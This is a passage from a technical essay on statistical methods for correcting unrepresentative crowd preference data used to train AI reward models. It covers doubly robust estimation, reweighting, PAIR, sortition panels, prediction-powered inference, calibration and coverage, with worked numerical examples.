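Weighting fails if the model of who takes part is wrong, and prediction fails if the model of people's answers is wrong. Chen and colleagues combine them in a *doubly robust* estimator, which needs only one of the models to be right:

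estimate = weighted average of m(x) over the reference sample + weighted average of (y − m(x)) over the crowd

Here y is a crowd judge's actual answer, m(x) is the predicted answer for someone with that judge's characteristics, and each crowd judge has weight 1/π(x). The first term is the prediction estimate. The second term adds the predictions' average error, estimated from the crowd.

Suppose the developer's model of the answers ignores age and predicts 62 percent for everybody. The first term is then 62. The model is 6 points too low for younger judges and 24 points too high for older ones, so with the correct weights the second term is 0.4 × 6 − 0.6 × 24 = −12, and the estimate is 50. If the predictions are right but the developer forgets to weight the crowd, the first term is 50. The errors average zero within each age group, so the second term is zero under any weights and the estimate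 is still 50. If the developer makes both mistakes, the first term is 62 and the second is zero, so the estimate remains 62.

Chen and colleagues tested this on 10,000 simulated pairs of samples, with 500 people in the crowd and 1,000 in the reference sample. Four characteristics affected both participation and the answer. The researchers then omitted one of these characteristics from one model or the other. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the true value, for characteristics that predict the answer moderately well.

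| Method | Both models right | Answer model wrong | Participation model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 28.2 | 28.2 | 28.2 |
| Weighting | −0.2 | −0.2 | 24.5 |
| Prediction | 0.1 | 24.5 | 0.1 |
| Doubly robust | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

The simulation omits the fourth characteristic from only one model at a time. It doesn't cover the most likely failure, where a developer never recorded that characteristic and has to omit it from both. Double robustness protects against misusing the recorded characteristics, for example by fitting a straight line to a curved relationship, but not against having recorded the wrong ones.

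The method therefore still assumes, as in the first section, that participation is unrelated to the answer among people with the same recorded characteristics and that everybody has some chance of taking part. It also assumes that one person's participation doesn't depend on another's, which rules out a crowd that grew because users of one forum recruited each other.

The most doubtful assumption is that participation is unrelated to the answer. Yang, Kim and Song (2019), in *Doubly Robust Inference when Combining Probability and Non-probability Samples with High-dimensional Data*, point out that the data cannot confirm it. Researchers usually respond by recording as many characteristics as possible, but irrelevant ones make the estimate less stable. Yang and colleagues propose first selecting the characteristics that predict either participation or the answer, then using all of them in both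 the participation model and the answer model. Including a characteristic that predicts only participation can reduce precision, but they keep it because the estimate may depend on it if the answer model is wrong.

### Older volunteers are not typical older people

In the example, weighting assumes that the older people in the crowd answer like older people in general. But older people who volunteer to judge chatbots may be unusually fond of them. Suppose they choose the agreeing reply 38 percent of the time, while older users as a whole choose it 30 percent of the time. The true share for the target is then 0.4 × 68 + 0.6 × 30, or about 45 percent, but the weighted crowd still gives 50. Neither doubling the crowd nor using the doubly robust estimator would help, because the error is in the 38 percent that both models learn from.

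The weighted figure is still much better than the raw one. By the measure from the previous section, the unweighted crowd is as accurate as about 9 random judgements and the weighted crowd as about 105. But the developer who believed that age explained everything thought the weighted crowd was as accurate as 5,200. Asking the 500 people in the reference sample for their opinions would have given a more accurate figure.

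Weighting by another characteristic as well might correct the error. Suppose half of the older volunteers use the assistant every day and choose agreement 48 percent of the time, while the other half use it occasionally and choose agreement 28 percent of the time. If only one in ten older users in the target population is a daily user, the true figure for older people is 0.1 × 48 + 0.9 × 28 = 30 percent. Weighting by age and frequency of use together then gives the right answer of 45 percent. Each occasional older user now has a weight of 5.4, which reduces the crowd's effective size to about 32,000. That loss is small, but the method works only if the developer thought to record frequency of use.

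Measurement bias is a separate problem, and weighting can make it worse. Suppose the interface raises older judges' preference for the agreeing reply by 10 points and doesn't affect younger judges'. A fifth of the judges in the raw crowd are older, so the bias adds 2 points to the overall figure. After weighting, older judges count for three-fifths of the total, so the bias adds 6 points. Detecting this bias requires an outside benchmark. *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* (2024) looks for measurement error by comparing six surveys of about 5,000 people each with benchmarks from sources such as official health surveys. No such benchmark exists for how people feel about a chatbot's replies.

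### How much bias weighting removes in real surveys

*For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* (Mercer, Lau and Kennedy, 2018) reports a large test of these methods by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. In June and July 2016, Pew had three commercial vendors put the same questions to their online volunteers, and each vendor supplied between 10,000 and 11,300 interviews. Pew then compared the answers with high-quality federal surveys on 24 questions, such as whether people had voted, smoked or received food stamps.

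The researchers tried raking, participation-probability weighting, matching, and four combinations of these. For matching, they drew a random sample from a model of the population, found the most similar volunteer for each person in it, and discarded the rest. They applied each method once with demographic characteristics alone and once with political ones added, such as party, ideology and voter registration.

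Before weighting, the volunteers' answers were off by 8.4 points on average. Demographic weighting reduced this to 7.6. Adding the political characteristics reduced it to 6.0 at best, so about 70 percent of the bias remained even with the best procedure. The choice of method made little difference, since no complex method beat raking by more than 0.3 points, whereas adding the political characteristics reduced the error by 1.4. Raising the sample size from 2,000 to 8,000 cut the margin of error after raking from 1.8 points to 0.5 but left the average bias at 6.3.

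Demographic weighting might do somewhat better on a crowd recruited without quotas. According to Pew Research Center's *Appendix A* (2018), the vendors had already filled quotas for age, sex, education, race and region, so weighting by the same characteristics had less to correct.

The average also hides large differences between topics. On political engagement, the volunteers were off by 22.3 points. Demographic weights removed only 2.9 of those points, and adding the political characteristics raised that to 11.7. Even then, the share who reported voting in 2014 was 17 points too high. Mercer and colleagues suspect that some respondents claimed to have voted when they hadn't, which weighting can't correct.

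Weighting increased the error on personal finances. The volunteers were poorer than the public but better educated. Weighting for education gave more influence to less educated people, who also tend to have less money, so the weighted sample was even poorer. A developer could similarly increase the error by weighting a crowd by age when it differs from the target population mainly in liking chatbots more.

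Later studies also find that weighting on demographics is not enough. *Health Estimate Differences Between Six Independent Web Surveys* (2023) compared volunteer samples with two probability samples. After demographic weighting, 36 percent of the differences from one probability sample and 50 percent from the other were still statistically significant. The volunteer samples also differed from each other by more than chance would explain, so two crowds weighted to the same population can still disagree. *Making Online Polls More Accurate* (2025), a review of these methods, concludes that online samples should be rich as well as big, which means recording more about each person.

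A recent British example shows how well weighting can work when it uses the right characteristics. *Doubly robust integration of nonprobability and probability survey data* (Seaman, Nyberg and colleagues, 2026) estimated the share of men aged 18 to 44 who had had sex with another man in the previous five years. The share was 3.2 percent in a probability survey of 3,628 men and 10.9 percent among 4,074 men in online volunteer surveys.

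| Estimate from the volunteers | Percent |
|---|---|
| Unweighted | 10.9 |
| Weighted by age and region | 10.9 |
| Doubly robust, basic demographics only | 11.0 |
| Doubly robust, 14 characteristics | 3.6 |

The last estimate removes about 95 percent of the gap. But the 14 characteristics included several attitudes and behaviours, as well as sexual identity, which is very close to the question itself. Once the models included these, age and region no longer predicted either participation or the answer. Seaman and colleagues could check the correction only because the probability survey had asked the same question.

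For preference data, the equivalent of sexual identity might be how people generally feel about being corrected. The developer would have to ask both the crowd and the reference sample about this in the same words. Age and education are easier to collect but probably much less useful. In the HUMAINE study, age, country, education and ethnicity together explained only about 1 percent of the variation in how individuals judge. If age alone accounted for all of that, the two age groups in the example would differ by about 10 points instead of 30, and reweighting would move the crowd's figure by 4 points instead of 12.

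### Copying the annotations of missing groups

Many developers are less familiar with training a model on weighted data than with averaging it. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) propose a simple way to do it in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*. Their method, Population-Aligned Instance Replication (PAIR), copies the judgements of underrepresented groups until the proportions match the target population.

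The method starts with post-stratification weights, multiplies them by a constant, and rounds them to whole numbers. In the running example, the weights of 0.5 and 3 become 1 and 6. The developer would keep one copy of every younger judge's comparison and six of every older judge's, for 200,000 rows in all. The copies contain no new information, so the effective size is still 50,000.

Eckman and colleagues tested PAIR on 3,000 tweets that people had labelled as offensive or not. They imagined a population that was half lenient and half strict. For each tweet, they took the share of 12 real annotators who had called it offensive, lowered it by 5 to 30 percentage points for the lenient type and raised it by the same amount for the strict type. They used these adjusted shares as probabilities to draw simulated labels for four training sets.

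| Training set | Lenient labels per tweet | Strict labels per tweet |
|---|---|---|
| Representative | 6 | 6 |
| Unbalanced, smaller | 6 | 3 |
| Unbalanced, larger | 9 | 3 |
| PAIR | 6 | 3, each used twice |

In the smaller unbalanced set, the lenient type supplies two-thirds of the labels and the strict type one-third. Their weights are 0.75 and 1.5, or 1 and 2 after multiplying by 4/3.

The researchers trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on each set and compared its predicted probability that each test tweet was offensive with the share of real annotators who had called it offensive. With unbalanced training data, the predictions became less accurate as the two types differed more. With PAIR, they stayed about as accurate as with representative data. Scores based only on whether the model's yes-or-no answers were right hardly differed between the four sets.

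A reward model uses the predicted probabilities, so a developer who checked only how often the model picks the right reply could miss the problem. If 62 percent of judges prefer a reply when the true figure is 52 percent, the same reply wins, but its reward lead is 0.49 instead of 0.08.

PAIR did not help with hate speech, which made up only 16.7 percent of the labels. Models trained on the unbalanced sets often did better than the one trained on representative data. Eckman and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of the label and the design of their simulation, and a simple calculation supports their explanation. If 5 percent of real annotators call a tweet hateful, the simulation might make the strict type 20 points more likely to do so and the lenient type 20 points less likely. The strict type's probability becomes 25 percent, but the lenient type's can't fall below zero, so it becomes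 0. A representative mix then averages 12.5 percent, more than double the 5 percent that the researchers used as the right answer. Leaving out half of the strict labels gives 8.3 percent, which looks more accurate. PAIR did show signs of improving the hate speech results on tweets that divided the real annotators, where this problem doesn't arise.

The test shows that copying can undo an imbalance when the developer knows exactly which groups differ. In the simulation, annotators differed only in type, and PAIR was given each annotator's type. Real annotators aren't labelled as strict or lenient, so the developer has to use age or education and hope it is a reasonable substitute.

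### A panel drawn by lottery from PRISM

In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) weight real preference data and train chat models on the result. Sortition means selecting citizens by lottery, as in a citizens' assembly. Their method, DemPO, draws a panel from the 1,394 people who judged replies in PRISM, using quotas to roughly match American adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. The largest panel that could meet these quotas had 145 members.

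Many different panels would satisfy the quotas. The lottery chooses among them in a way that makes the smallest individual chance of selection as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on. People from groups that are scarce in PRISM end up with a high chance of selection. Sana and colleagues use these chances in two ways. The *hard panel* is a single draw, and the model trains only on its members' comparisons. The *soft panel* keeps everybody and multiplies each person's influence by their chance of selection. (Chen and colleagues divide by a probability because theirs is the chance of entering the crowd. Here it is the chance of being picked from the crowd for a representative panel.)

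The two are closely related. If L is a person's average training loss and π is that person's chance of selection, the loss on a hard panel, averaged over all the panels the lottery might draw, is

(1/145) × sum of π × L over all 1,394 people

This is exactly the loss that the soft panel minimises.

To compare the results, the researchers used 75 principles that about 1,000 American adults had written and voted on for an earlier project. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle, and five versions of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, answered all 3,000. Four of the versions had been trained with Direct Preference Optimization for the same number of steps, and the fifth was untrained. GPT-5.2 then ranked the five answers to each question by how well they followed the principle. It did this five times, with the answers in a new random order each time.

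| Training data | People | Comparisons | Rivals beaten, out of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard panel | 145 | 5,737 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's own US subset | 230 | 9,541 | 2.12 |
| Soft panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2.01 |
| All of PRISM, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.93 |
| No preference training | 0 | 0 | 1.49 |

The hard panel's model beat the unweighted one 61.8 percent of the time, compared with 52.0 percent for the soft panel's model. The ranking was the same for two smaller Llama models.

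The hard panel's lead over the soft one is surprising, because the soft panel's loss is the average of the hard panels' losses and uses ten times as many comparisons. Sana and colleagues do not test an explanation. They suggest that the lottery's fairness to scarce groups helped the hard panel beat the US subset, but the soft weights come from the same lottery, so this can't explain the hard panel's lead over the soft one.

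Luck is one possible reason, since the researchers drew a single panel and some panels will suit the 75 principles better than others. Their confidence intervals are narrow because they account for variation between rankings but not between panels.

Repetition could also explain the hard panel's advantage. Every model trained for 3,538 steps, which covered the full dataset twice but the hard panel's comparisons about 20 times, so training on the hard panel changed the model more. When the researchers shortened the hard panel's training so that the overall change was about the same, it still came first, but its model had still trained on each comparison about 12 times. In the table, the models trained on less preference data do better, which would also be expected if the advantage came from repeating a small dataset and had little to do with who was in it. A panel of 145 people drawn without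 quotas would help separate these explanations, but none of the five models was trained on one.

Even the soft panel's small lead over the unweighted data has two possible causes. The soft panel gives every person the same total influence, however many comparisons they made, and then applies the demographic weights. The unweighted version does neither, so the improvement might come from no longer overcounting the most active judges.

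In the evaluation, GPT-5.2 ranked the hard panel's model as following these principles most closely. Its rankings mostly agreed across five runs, which makes the result less likely to be noise. But this agreement isn't evidence that Americans would rank the answers the same way, and GPT-5.2 also wrote the questions. The results also don't support the paper's claim that representativeness works better at the collection stage than as a later correction, because the researchers selected the hard panel from existing data.

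The evidence that the panel represents Americans is also weak. Only 56 of its 145 members were recorded as being in the United States, and 27 were in the United Kingdom. A British judge of the right age, religion and education can fill an American quota, just as an older volunteer stands in for older people in general. Meeting the quota doesn't show whether that judge would give the same answer as a similar American.

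## Subtracting the crowd's average error

Trusted judgements can correct for crowd members who answer differently from the people they represent, which reweighting can't do. If the crowd chooses the agreeing reply on 62 percent of 500 randomly drawn pairs, and trusted judges choose it on 50 percent of the same pairs, the developer can subtract the 12-point difference from the crowd's figure for the other 100,000 pairs.

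Survey statisticians call this the *difference estimator*:

estimate = crowd average on the large set − average of (crowd label − trusted label) on the small set

A label is 1 if the judge chose the agreeing reply and 0 if the judge chose the correcting one.

Let c be the share of agreeing replies the crowd would choose if it judged every real conversation, and t the share the trusted judges would choose. Over many repetitions, the first term averages c and the second averages c − t, so the estimate averages c − (c − t) = t. The crowd's share cancels, whether it is 62 or 95 percent. The estimate would be right on average even if the crowd clicked at random, though it would be less precise.

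The same formula can be rearranged:

estimate = trusted average on the small set + (crowd average on the large set − crowd average on the small set)

This form uses the crowd to detect an unlucky draw. Suppose the 500 pairs include too many attractive agreeing replies, so that the trusted judges choose agreement 52 percent of the time and the crowd 64 percent. The crowd chose it only 62 percent of the time on the large set, which suggests that the draw favours agreement by 2 points. The estimate is therefore 52 + (62 − 64) = 50 percent.

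This works only if both sets of pairs come from the same population. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026), a practical guide to these methods, lists this as its first assumption. The crowd in the first section's example judged well but saw too many trivial mistakes, which violates the assumption. On 500 random pairs, the crowd and the trusted judges would both choose agreement 50 percent of the time, so the measured error would be zero and the estimate would stay at 62 percent. Subtracting the average error corrects bad judgements but not a bad mix of prompts, so the developer has to reweight the prompts first or give the crowd a random sample of conversations.

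### When the crowd never judged the trusted pairs

A developer who inherited a crowd set from a public site may be unable to send the site's voters 500 more pairs. The developer can instead use a reward model trained on the crowd's comparisons, which predicts how the crowd would choose on any pair.

The predictions must then replace the crowd's labels in both sets. Suppose the trusted labels favor agreement 50 percent of the time and the crowd's labels 62 percent, but the model predicts 66 percent, both on the trusted pairs and on a large random sample of conversations. Mixing real crowd labels with predictions gives 62 − (66 − 50) = 46 percent, which is 4 points too low. Using predictions throughout gives 66 − (66 − 50) = 50 percent. The estimate would be right on average with any fixed rule that assigns a number to each pair, so the model's poor imitation of the crowd doesn't bias it.

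A model can also score conversations that nobody has judged, so the developer can apply it to 100,000 conversations drawn at random from the logs. This sample has the right mix of prompts even if the crowd's mix was wrong. An AI judge can also score them, without any crowd data.

The model must not train on the trusted labels used to correct it, because it would fit those 500 pairs unusually well and its errors on them would be smaller than its errors elsewhere. Song and colleagues call this double-dipping and show, with data on house prices, that it makes confidence intervals too narrow. A developer who also wants to train on the trusted labels can divide them into five parts, train on four, measure the errors on the fifth, and repeat with each of the other parts held out.

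### A survey estimator from the 1970s

Machine-learning researchers call this method *prediction-powered inference* (PPI), a name Angelopoulos and colleagues gave it in 2023. Mozer (2026) points out in *PPI is the Difference Estimator* that the PPI formula for an average is identical to one Cassel, Särndal and Wretman published in 1976. Survey statisticians typically had predictions for a whole population, based on census or administrative records, and true answers for a sample, while PPI users have predictions from a machine-learning model and a small number of human labels. The "rectifier" in PPI papers is what survey statisticians call the average residual.

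A later version, PPI++, adds a number λ that controls how much the crowd counts:

estimate = trusted average on the small set + λ × (crowd average on the large set − crowd average on the small set)

Setting λ = 1 gives the plain correction, and setting λ = 0 ignores the crowd. Any value fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased, because the bracketed term averages zero. Mozer identifies this version with the *generalized regression estimator*, another standard survey tool, in which λ is the slope from a regression of the trusted labels on the crowd's.

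The two fields differ over what is random. In survey sampling, the logged conversations are fixed and only the developer's draw of 500 is random, so the result describes the logged conversations. PPI treats the logged conversations themselves as draws from an endless supply, so its result also covers next month's conversations if users keep asking the same sorts of things. With a crowd set this large, the two margins of error are almost the same.

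According to Mozer, PPI can borrow from survey sampling the rules for choosing which items get expensive labels, such as the Neyman allocation described earlier, and the routine checks for whether errors differ between groups. Mozer knows of no such checks in the PPI literature. They matter particularly for AI judges, because providers often update their models without notice. If an old version scored the trusted pairs and a new one scored the rest, the developer will subtract the old judge's error from the new judge's figure. Survey statisticians can in turn use PPI's convenient software and its general method, which extends beyond averages to quantiles, regression coefficients and any other quantity that minimises a convex loss.

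The algebra confirms Mozer's main point, but the survey literature is only one source of these estimators. *"Calibeating" Prediction-Powered Inference* (van der Laan and van der Laan, 2026) also traces them to research on missing data from the 1990s. The doubly robust estimator in the previous section is closely related, but it used errors from the crowd, so the developer had to model people's chances of taking part. Here the errors come from the trusted set, and the developer chose the chances of selection, so the correction doesn't depend on getting a participation model right.

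### How many trusted labels the crowd is worth

The precision of the plain correction depends on how much the crowd's error varies from pair to pair, not on its average size. Suppose the crowd agrees with the trusted judges on 80 percent of pairs, wrongly favours the agreeing reply on 16 percent, and wrongly favours the correcting reply on 4 percent. The average error is 16 − 4 = 12 points, and the variance of the error is 0.16 + 0.04 − 0.12² = 0.1856. The trusted labels have a variance of 0.25. With 500 trusted labels, the corrected estimate is therefore as precise as an estimate from 500 × 0.25/0.1856, or about 673, trusted labels alone.

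Choosing λ well does better. With a very large crowd set, the variance of the estimate is

(variance of trusted labels − 2λ × covariance + λ² × variance of crowd labels) / n

where n is the number of trusted labels, and the covariance is between the two labels on the same pair. This is smallest when λ equals the covariance divided by the variance of the crowd's labels. Both groups choose agreement on 46 percent of pairs, so the covariance is 0.46 − 0.62 × 0.50 = 0.15. The crowd's variance is 0.62 × 0.38, or about 0.236, which makes the best λ about 0.64. Putting this value back into the formula shows that the trusted set is now worth

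n / (1 − r²)

labels, where r is the correlation between the crowd's labels and the trusted ones. Here r² is 0.38, so the 500 labels are worth about 809. The margin of error falls from 4.4 points to 3.4.

The table compares this crowd with two less reliable ones. All three choose agreement 62 percent of the time and are 12 points too high on average.

| Agreement with trusted judges | Wrongly favours agreeing / correcting reply | Best λ | Worth with plain correction | Worth with best λ |
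|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16% / 4% | 0.64 | 673 | 809 |
| 72% | 20% / 8% | 0.47 | 471 | 629 |
| 63% | 24.5% / 12.5% | 0.28 | 352 | 539 |

The middle row has the same pattern of disagreement as the table of 500 pairs in the section on drawing the trusted set. With that crowd, the plain correction reduces 500 trusted labels to the equivalent of 471, so the developer would do better to ignore the crowd. At 63 percent agreement, the loss is much larger. In this example, the plain correction helps only if agreement exceeds about 74 percent. In general, the variance formula that Song and colleagues give implies that the plain correction does harm when the best λ is below one half.

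With the best λ, the difference estimator gains the equivalent of 39 labels from the worst of these crowds and 309 from the best. Pooling with the best weight gained only 17, because it treats the crowd's figure as an estimate of the true one. The difference estimator uses only the crowd's judgement of which pairs favour agreement more than others.

No amount of crowd data can raise the value of the trusted set above n/(1 − r²). At 80 percent agreement, the first 5,000 crowd comparisons raise it from 500 to 766. Another 95,000 raise it to 807, and an infinite number would add only two more. To go further, the developer needs more trusted labels, or crowd labels that correlate more strongly with them. Doubling the value of the trusted set takes a correlation of about 0.71.

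Mistakes by the trusted judges also lower the maximum gain. If 10 percent of their answers flip at random, a crowd that always matched their intended answers would have a correlation of only 0.8 with their recorded ones, and 500 trusted labels could be worth at most 1,389 such labels.

### How much automatic judges save

The formula also gives the share of trusted labels a developer can save without losing precision, which is r². Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, calculated this share for automatic scores of machine translation. They used six public datasets in which people had rated the output of 11 to 17 translation systems, and tested 25 to 35 automatic metrics on each. For every pair of systems, they correlated the sentence-level differences in a metric's scores with the differences in human ratings, then averaged the squared correlations.

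The best metric in each dataset reduced the number of human ratings needed by 9 to 19 percent. BLEU, an older metric that counts words and phrases shared with a reference translation, reduced it by 0.3 to 4.3 percent. With a 19 percent reduction, about 405 ratings would be as useful as 500, which helps but still leaves most of the rating to people. These percentages may not carry over to preferences between chatbot replies, since they come from ratings of translations.

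Metrics that ranked whole systems well did not always save many labels. On Japanese-to-English translation, XLsim's average scores for the systems correlated at 0.987 with the human averages, the highest of the 35 metrics, but it saved only 5.6 percent of ratings. Averaging over more than a thousand sentences cancels many of a metric's mistakes on individual sentences. The correction helps only when the metric is right about individual sentences, so a developer shouldn't choose an AI judge for this purpose by its leaderboard ranking.

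The experiments also show why the correction is worth having even when it saves little. Gao and colleagues calculated 95 percent intervals using only scores from GEMBA, which asks a language model to rate translations. These intervals contained the true difference between systems only about 30 percent of the time. Intervals corrected with human ratings contained it close to 95 percent of the time and were still narrower than intervals from the human ratings alone.

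Very small trusted sets are riskier, because the developer has to estimate λ from the same labels. In a simulation by Gao and colleagues with 20 human labels and a correlation of 0.7, a test that should have given false alarms 5 percent of the time did so 10 to 12 percent of the time. A permutation test, which compares the result with those from randomly flipped signs, stayed close to 5 percent.

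Evidence from chatbot preferences is less encouraging. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (Xu and Sun, 2026) used votes from LMArena to estimate how often one of OpenAI's GPT-4 models beat its rivals, with GPT-5.2 as the AI judge. The judge agreed with the human voters on 72 percent of comparisons, the same rate as in the middle row of the table above. But its correlation with their votes was only 0.18, so 500 human labels would be worth about 517 instead of 629.

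The agreement rate is misleading here because the GPT-4 model won 76 percent of its comparisons. A judge that always picked that model would have agreed with the voters more often than GPT-5.2 did, without helping to identify the comparisons the model lost. Developers should therefore report the correlation as well as the agreement rate.

Xu and Sun found that PPI++ gave only marginally better estimates than the human labels alone. They got lower errors by training a classifier to predict where the judge and the voters would agree, and using the judge's labels only there. The estimate stays unbiased because the same filter applies to both sets. However, training the classifier also takes human labels, which a developer should include in the total the method requires.

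### Scores on the wrong scale

The plain correction can fail much more badly when the judge gives scores instead of choices. Van der Laan and van der Laan tested this on a public collection of human preferences between chatbot replies. They estimated how often people preferred each chatbot to its rivals, counting ties as half a win. They took scores from several public reward models and repeatedly hid all but a small random sample of the human labels. With 100 human labels, the average results were as follows.

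| Method | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.001425 | 3.8 points |
| Plain correction | 0.495 | 70 points |
| Correction after linear calibration | 0.001391 | 3.7 points |

The plain correction did far worse than guessing 50 percent for every chatbot, which could never be off by more than 50 percentage points. The correction was unbiased, but its variance was enormous because a reward model's scores are not probabilities and can have almost any range. If the scores have a standard deviation of 7, an average of 100 scores has a standard error of 0.7, which is 70 percentage points on a scale from 0 to 1.

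*Calibration* puts the scores on the right scale first. In the linear version, the developer fits a straight line to the labelled pairs to predict the human label from the score, then replaces every score with the line's prediction. When the crowd gives simple choices, each prediction is the percentage of the time that the trusted judges choose the agreeing reply after a given crowd choice. If the crowd and the trusted judges make the same choice on 80 percent of pairs, this is 46/62 = 74.2 percent when the crowd chooses the agreeing reply and 4/38 = 10.5 percent when it chooses the correcting reply. The developer replaces each crowd vote with the matching percentage, and the average over the large set is 0.62 × 74.2 + 0.38 × 10.5 = 50 percent.

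The gap between 74.2 and 10.5 percent is 0.64, the same as the best λ. They match because linear calibration and PPI++ give essentially the same estimate of an average in large samples, as van der Laan and van der Laan prove. This equivalence holds only if λ can take any value, but the official PPI software limits it to between 0 and 1. On three standard test datasets, a version without this limit had a lower error in 29 of 30 comparisons. A developer using the software should check whether the limit is affecting the result, particularly if the scores cover too narrow a range or run in the wrong direction.

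A curve can do better than a straight line when the relationship isn't linear. *Isotonic* calibration fits a curve that can take any shape as long as it never falls as the score rises. It is more flexible than a straight line but needs more labels. In simulations with 20 labels, its confidence intervals contained the true value only 81 to 87 percent of the time.

Calibration removed the damage in the chatbot experiment, but the reward models still contributed very little. With 100 human labels, the error was 2.4 percent lower than with the labels alone, which made them about as useful as 102 labels. With 400 labels, the error was 2.6 percent lower. On a second benchmark, which tested telling correct answers from incorrect ones, calibration reduced the error by about 10 percent. These reward models seem to be better at recognising a right answer than at predicting which reply people will like.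 The figures are averages over several reward models, so a better one could help more.

### One correction for different kinds of prompt

So far the aim has been to estimate a single average, but a reward model has to be accurate on each kind of prompt. Suppose a fifth of prompts are medical, and the crowd overstates the preference for agreement by 20 points on those and by 10 points on the rest. The average error is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 10 = 12 points. Subtracting 12 everywhere gives the right overall share, but it leaves the estimate 8 points too high for medical prompts and 2 points too low for the others.

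An 8-point error left after the correction can change which reply the model favours. Suppose the trusted judges would choose the agreeing reply on 45 percent of medical prompts, the crowd chooses it on 65 percent, and the corrected figure is 53 percent. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the agreeing reply's reward is then 0.12 higher than the correcting reply's, instead of 0.20 lower. With the same penalty as in the earlier examples (τ = 0.1), a model that started out neutral would favour agreeing with the mistaken patient by about 3 to 1, when it should favour correcting the patient by about 7 to 1.

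More trusted labels would not help, because they would only measure the 12-point average more precisely. Mozer derives the general result for randomised trials in which a language model scores essays. If the scoring errors differ between the treatment and control groups, one pooled correction shifts both groups by the same amount and leaves the difference between them as biased as before.

The same thing happens when a developer compares two versions of an assistant. If the crowd overrates a flattering new version by 12 points and the old one by 4, a pooled correction might subtract 8 from both. The new version's advantage would be 8 points too large both before and after the correction.

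The remedy is to estimate a separate correction for each group. In the medical example, suppose 100 of the 500 trusted comparisons are medical. In each group, the crowd wrongly favours the correcting reply on 4 percent of prompts. It wrongly favours the agreeing reply on 24 percent of medical prompts and 14 percent of the others. The table gives the typical error in points.

| Correction | Medical prompts | Other prompts |
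|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| One average for all prompts | 8.2 | 2.8 |
| Separate averages | 4.9 | 2.1 |
| Separate averages, each with its best λ | 4.3 | 1.9 |

Separate corrections are better for both kinds of prompt here, but the medical figure is still imprecise. The 100 trusted medical labels alone would have a typical error of 5.0 points. Reducing the error of the plain medical correction to 2 points would take 600 medical comparisons, more than the whole trusted set contains.

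Splitting the trusted set further soon stops working. With 50 topics and ten trusted comparisons in each, a separate plain correction for each topic has a standard error of about 14 points, which is larger than the average error it is meant to remove. The developer could shrink each topic's correction towards the overall 12 points, using the same formula that Raj applied to individual raters. If the crowd's true errors vary between topics with a standard deviation of 4 points, each topic's own evidence gets only about 8 percent of the weight. A topic where the crowd is 20 points too high would then be corrected by about 12.6 points on average, leaving most of its excess error in place.

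The developer may not notice that the medical prompts are different. With 100 medical comparisons and 400 others, a standard significance test would detect the 10-point difference in error between the two groups only about 47 percent of the time. It is therefore safer to decide in advance which kinds of prompt could do the most harm and draw enough trusted comparisons from each to correct it separately.

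## Checking that the two sets cover the same ground

To correct the crowd's judgements of medical prompts separately, a developer needs trusted judgements of medical prompts. Measuring the crowd's error on other subjects gives no evidence about its error on medicine. Reweighting has a similar weakness, because no weight can increase the influence of a group with no members in the sample. Both methods depend on *coverage*, which means that every part of the target population has some chance of appearing in the sample.

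In preference data, coverage applies to people, prompts and pairs of replies. The judges should include every kind of person whose opinion counts, and the prompts should include every kind that users will send. The pairs should include every kind of choice the reward model will have to make, such as between two equally clear replies when only one flatters the user.

Which set needs broad coverage depends on the method. Reweighting works only if the crowd includes every group of people, while subtracting the crowd's average error works only if the trusted set includes every kind of prompt and response pair. If the crowd has no judges over 60, a developer can't reweight it to represent older users but can still subtract its error, because the trusted judges set the standard and the crowd's votes only help to predict the trusted judges' votes.

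Coverage also depends on how finely the developer sorts people and prompts. *Review of Quasi-Randomization Approaches for Estimation from Non-probability Samples* (Beresovsky, Gershunskaya and Savitsky, 2023) points out that two samples usually overlap well enough on large demographic groups but often not on detailed categories. Ten languages, ten topics and three levels of stakes make 300 kinds of prompt. Even if all 300 were equally common, a random draw of 500 prompts would miss about 56 of them.

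### Three kinds of gap

| Where the gap is | Example | What the developer can still estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd set only | The crowd never judged prompts in Swahili | The whole target, using only trusted labels for Swahili |
| Trusted set only | No trusted comparison is medical | The other prompts, and a range for the whole target |
| Both sets | Voice conversations, launched after the labelling | The old kinds of prompt, and a range for the whole if the share of voice conversations is known |

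A gap in the crowd set does the least harm. Suppose a fifth of the target's prompts are of kinds the crowd never judged, and 100 of the 500 trusted comparisons come from that fifth. The developer uses only those 100 to estimate the result for that fifth, and combines the other 400 with the crowd's judgments for the rest. If the crowd agrees with the trusted judges 80 percent of the time, as in the best example in the previous section, the overall standard error is about 1.9 points, compared with 1.8 if the crowd had judged every kind of prompt and 2.2 with no crowd data at all.

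When both sets have the same gap, comparing them with each other won't reveal it. The developer has to compare them with recent conversations from the deployed system. If a random sample of 500 recent conversations doesn't include a particular kind, that kind probably makes up less than 0.6 percent of the total. Before a new feature launches, the developer has no conversations about it to sample, and so has to guess how people will use it and which replies they will prefer.

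### A range instead of an estimate

Suppose the trusted set omits a fifth of the target's prompts, and the trusted judges choose the agreeing reply 50 percent of the time on the rest. If p is the unknown share for the missing fifth, the overall share is

0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × p

Since p can be anything from 0 to 100 percent, the overall share can be anything from 40 to 60 percent. With 500 trusted comparisons, each end of this range has a standard error of about 1.8 points. Another 100,000 trusted comparisons on the same kinds of prompt would remove nearly all of that error, but the range would still be 20 points wide.

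Adding a hundred trusted comparisons from the missing fifth to the original 500 is far more useful. The overall estimate then has a standard error of about 2 points, or a 95 percent margin of error of about 4 points either way.

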